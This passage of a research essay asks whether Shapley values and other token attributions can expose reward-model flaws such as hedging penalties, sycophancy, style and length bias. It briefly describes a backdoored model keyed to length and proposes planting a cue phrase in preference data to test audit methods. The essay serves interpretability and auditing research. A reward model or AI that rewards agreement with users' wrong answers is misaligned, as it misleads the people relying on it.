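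This was a favourable setting for Shapley values. The baseline was BERT's own mask token, and the researchers had trained the classifiers on masked texts, so the incomplete texts resembled the training data. Reward models built from chatbots usually have neither advantage.

A third test was more like that situation. The task was to find a harmful request inside a longer prompt that disguised it, using the chatbot Vicuna-7B with a space as the baseline. For three kinds of disguise, Shapley values had F1 scores of 0.63, 0.37 and 0.19, and LIME had 0.65, 0.33 and 0.36, so Shapley values no longer had a large advantage. We can't attribute this change to the baseline, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The test is also valid only if the harmful request caused the prompt to be flagged, and the disguise itself may have looked suspicious.

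### Hedging, sycophancy and style

None of these tests used a reward model, but researchers have found several flaws in reward models by other means. We can ask whether token attributions would have revealed those flaws.

The hedging penalty that Fein and colleagues measured is the easiest case because the hedge is a single phrase at the start of the answer. An auditor could treat that phrase as one unit and use the direct version of the answer as the baseline, and the phrase would then get the whole penalty. But a negative value isn't always a flaw. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. All five models tended to penalise hedging in wrong answers too, which is a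 flaw, but an auditor would notice it only by knowing which answers were wrong.

Sycophancy is harder to detect with attributions. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. In 24% to 63% of cases, the models then preferred the response that agreed with the user. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 point without the suggestion and trails by 0.5 with it. If we attribute the score to the words of the response, using the correct answer as the baseline, the wrong answer's words get a total of 0.5. That total is accurate, but it doesn't show that the user's suggestion put the wrong answer ahead.

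To find the reason, the auditor has to treat the suggestion as a single unit and attribute the wrong answer's lead instead of its score. The suggestion moves this lead from −1 to 0.5, so its attribution is 1.5. The auditor can detect the sycophancy this way only if they already suspect the prompt and set up the comparison to test it.

Another flaw is that reward scores can depend on writing style. For 4,800 responses, Fein and colleagues correlated the reward scores with how typical each text was of a particular language model's writing, relative to other language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute size, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Such a preference is spread across many ordinary word choices, so no single token would stand out. Removing words probably also destroys the style, since a text full of gaps doesn't resemble any language model's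 writing. An auditor would need to find a pattern across many responses, and correlating the complete responses' scores with a measure of style is simpler than looking for it in token attributions.

### Length

For length, the masking scheme alone can decide whether attributions reveal the bias. Take a reward model whose score is k times the number of tokens, whatever they say. With deletion, adding a token to any coalition raises the score by k, so every token in a response gets k. If a padding token takes the place of each absent token and counts towards the length, every coalition has the same score and every token gets 0:

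$$v_{\text{delete}}(S) = k|S| \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = k, \qquad\qquad v_{\text{pad}}(S) = kn \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

Both calculations are correct, and both use the same reward model and response. Other schemes give the following results:

| Treatment of absent tokens | Attribution of each token |
|---|---|
| Deletion | k |
| One placeholder for each absent token | 0 |
| One placeholder for each run of absent tokens | k, except k/2 for the first and last tokens |
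| Attention masking, if the model counts visible tokens | k |
| Attention masking, if the model uses the last token's position number | 0 |
| A rival response of the same length, matched token by token | 0 |

The third row corresponds to a setting in the SHAP library. A token in the middle of the text gets the full k because adding it is as likely to split a gap in two as to close one, so on average it doesn't change the number of placeholders. The first and last tokens can close a gap but can't split one.

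Even with deletion, the bias would be easy to miss. Fein and colleagues tested length with correct maths answers, each written in a concise version averaging 171 words and a wordy version averaging 477. If every word added 0.01 points, the wordy version would lead by about 3 points, and the predicted chance that people preferred it would be 96%. But each word's attribution would rise by only 0.01, which is hard to notice beside a word worth half a point. Adding the same amount to every word also leaves their ranking unchanged. An auditor could check whether words such as "the" and "of" have the same small value throughout, but few people would think to do this unless they already suspected a length bias.

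Real length bias is probably mixed with other causes. A wordy answer may repeat itself or bury its conclusion, and a reward model could react to the repetition instead of the number of words. Repeated sentences could then get negative attributions even with padding. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) studied a model trained to react to length itself. Integrated gradients gave more credit to tokens around and after the length limit, but no single word stood out. *MetaBackdoor* treated this only as a hint and used controlled changes to the input to identify the cause.

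Answer order causes a similar problem. Fein and colleagues found that an answer's position in a list of options affected all five reward models. Deleting the first option moves the others up, so the first option's attribution combines the effect of its content with the effect of that shift. Replacing the option with a placeholder would keep the others in place.

### Scoring every one-token response

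*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided incomplete text by using single tokens as responses. Ten reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens per model, as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variants of "love" scored highest for one model, and "freedom" scored highest for another from the same developer.

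With only one unit, the Shapley value is the response's score minus the baseline's. Changing the baseline shifts all the values by the same amount, so in this rare case the masking scheme doesn't affect the ranking of tokens.

Two of the results would be difficult to get from attributions in ordinary responses. More common words tended to score higher, and for most of the models this was true even when the question was about the worst thing ever. This pattern appears only in a comparison of thousands of words. Several models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. To check this against human opinion, Christian and colleagues used a website where people compare pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the site's users but 6,591st on average for the reward models.

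Attributions could show a low value for a group's name in a response. With a blank baseline, though, that value would combine the effect of naming any group with the effect of naming that particular one. Another group's name would be a better baseline. If two complete responses differ only in which group they name, comparing their scores measures the effect of changing the name without Shapley values.

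One-word responses may also be off-distribution, because reward models train mostly on longer answers and many of the tokens were fragments of words or computer code. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that a word can be appropriate in one context and not in another. The score of a one-word response therefore doesn't measure how much the same word would add to a full paragraph.

### Planted-cue tests

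The clearest test is to plant a cue during training, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether attributions find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* with classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, labelled the copies according to those tokens, and added them to the training data. The resulting models were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts where only the cue determined the label. Models trained without the cue were 50% accurate on those texts, so nothing else in them could have revealed the label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

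They tested gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, but not Shapley values. The results could vary greatly with the choice of baseline and of logits or probabilities. Some of the most popular settings did badly even with simple cues.

One cue was a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. If the probability of the predicted label is 0.5 when either token is missing and 1 when both are present, each token has a Shapley value of 0.25. These values correctly identify the two tokens but don't show that their order matters.

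Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran a more recent test that does include Shapley values. It covers language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay planted rules in the instructions, such as one that either of two code words could trigger, and tested both deletion and a mask placeholder. When either word could trigger the rule, Shapley interaction values based on logits identified the pair in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 57% to 82% for those based on probabilities. When a rule required both words, the two scales did about equally well. The choice of scale can therefore affect whether an attribution method finds a known cause. However, an auditor of a reward model is looking for preferences learned in training, which are a different kind of cause from a rule in the instructions.

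No one seems to have tested whether Shapley values recover a planted cue in a reward model under several masking schemes, though the test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train one reward model on preference data with added pairs in which the preferred response is always the one with a certain harmless phrase, regardless of quality, and a second model without those pairs. They would first measure the phrase's effect by adding it to complete responses, then compute Shapley values for both models under each masking scheme (deletion, attention masking, padding, an ellipsis and generated text). The phrase should rank near the top for the first model but not the second. If it ranked high for both, the masking scheme would probably be responsible.

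The test should include several kinds of cue. If the reward model prefers longer responses, the attributions should show that preference when missing text is deleted, but not when it is replaced with padding of the same length. Interventional Shapley values should give no credit to a phrase that often accompanies the cue but has no effect of its own, whereas conditional ones would probably give it some. A preference for agreeing with the user would test whether the method can find a cause in the prompt.

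There may also be a way to do this without training a new reward model. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by finding a direction, p, in the reward model's final internal state, h, that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removing it. In a model that multiplies this state by a list of weights, w, the change in the score is

$$r - r' = (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

where r′ is the corrected score and p has length 1. In the older model that rewarded wordiness, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. By additivity, the difference between a token's attributions in the two versions is its attribution for the part that was removed. Researchers could check whether each masking scheme spreads this part across the tokens or misses it.

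A test with a planted cue can rule out a masking scheme that fails to detect it, but several schemes could all detect the cue and still give different attributions to every other word. A strong artificial cue is also easier to detect than a slight preference that a reward model has learned from thousands of human choices.
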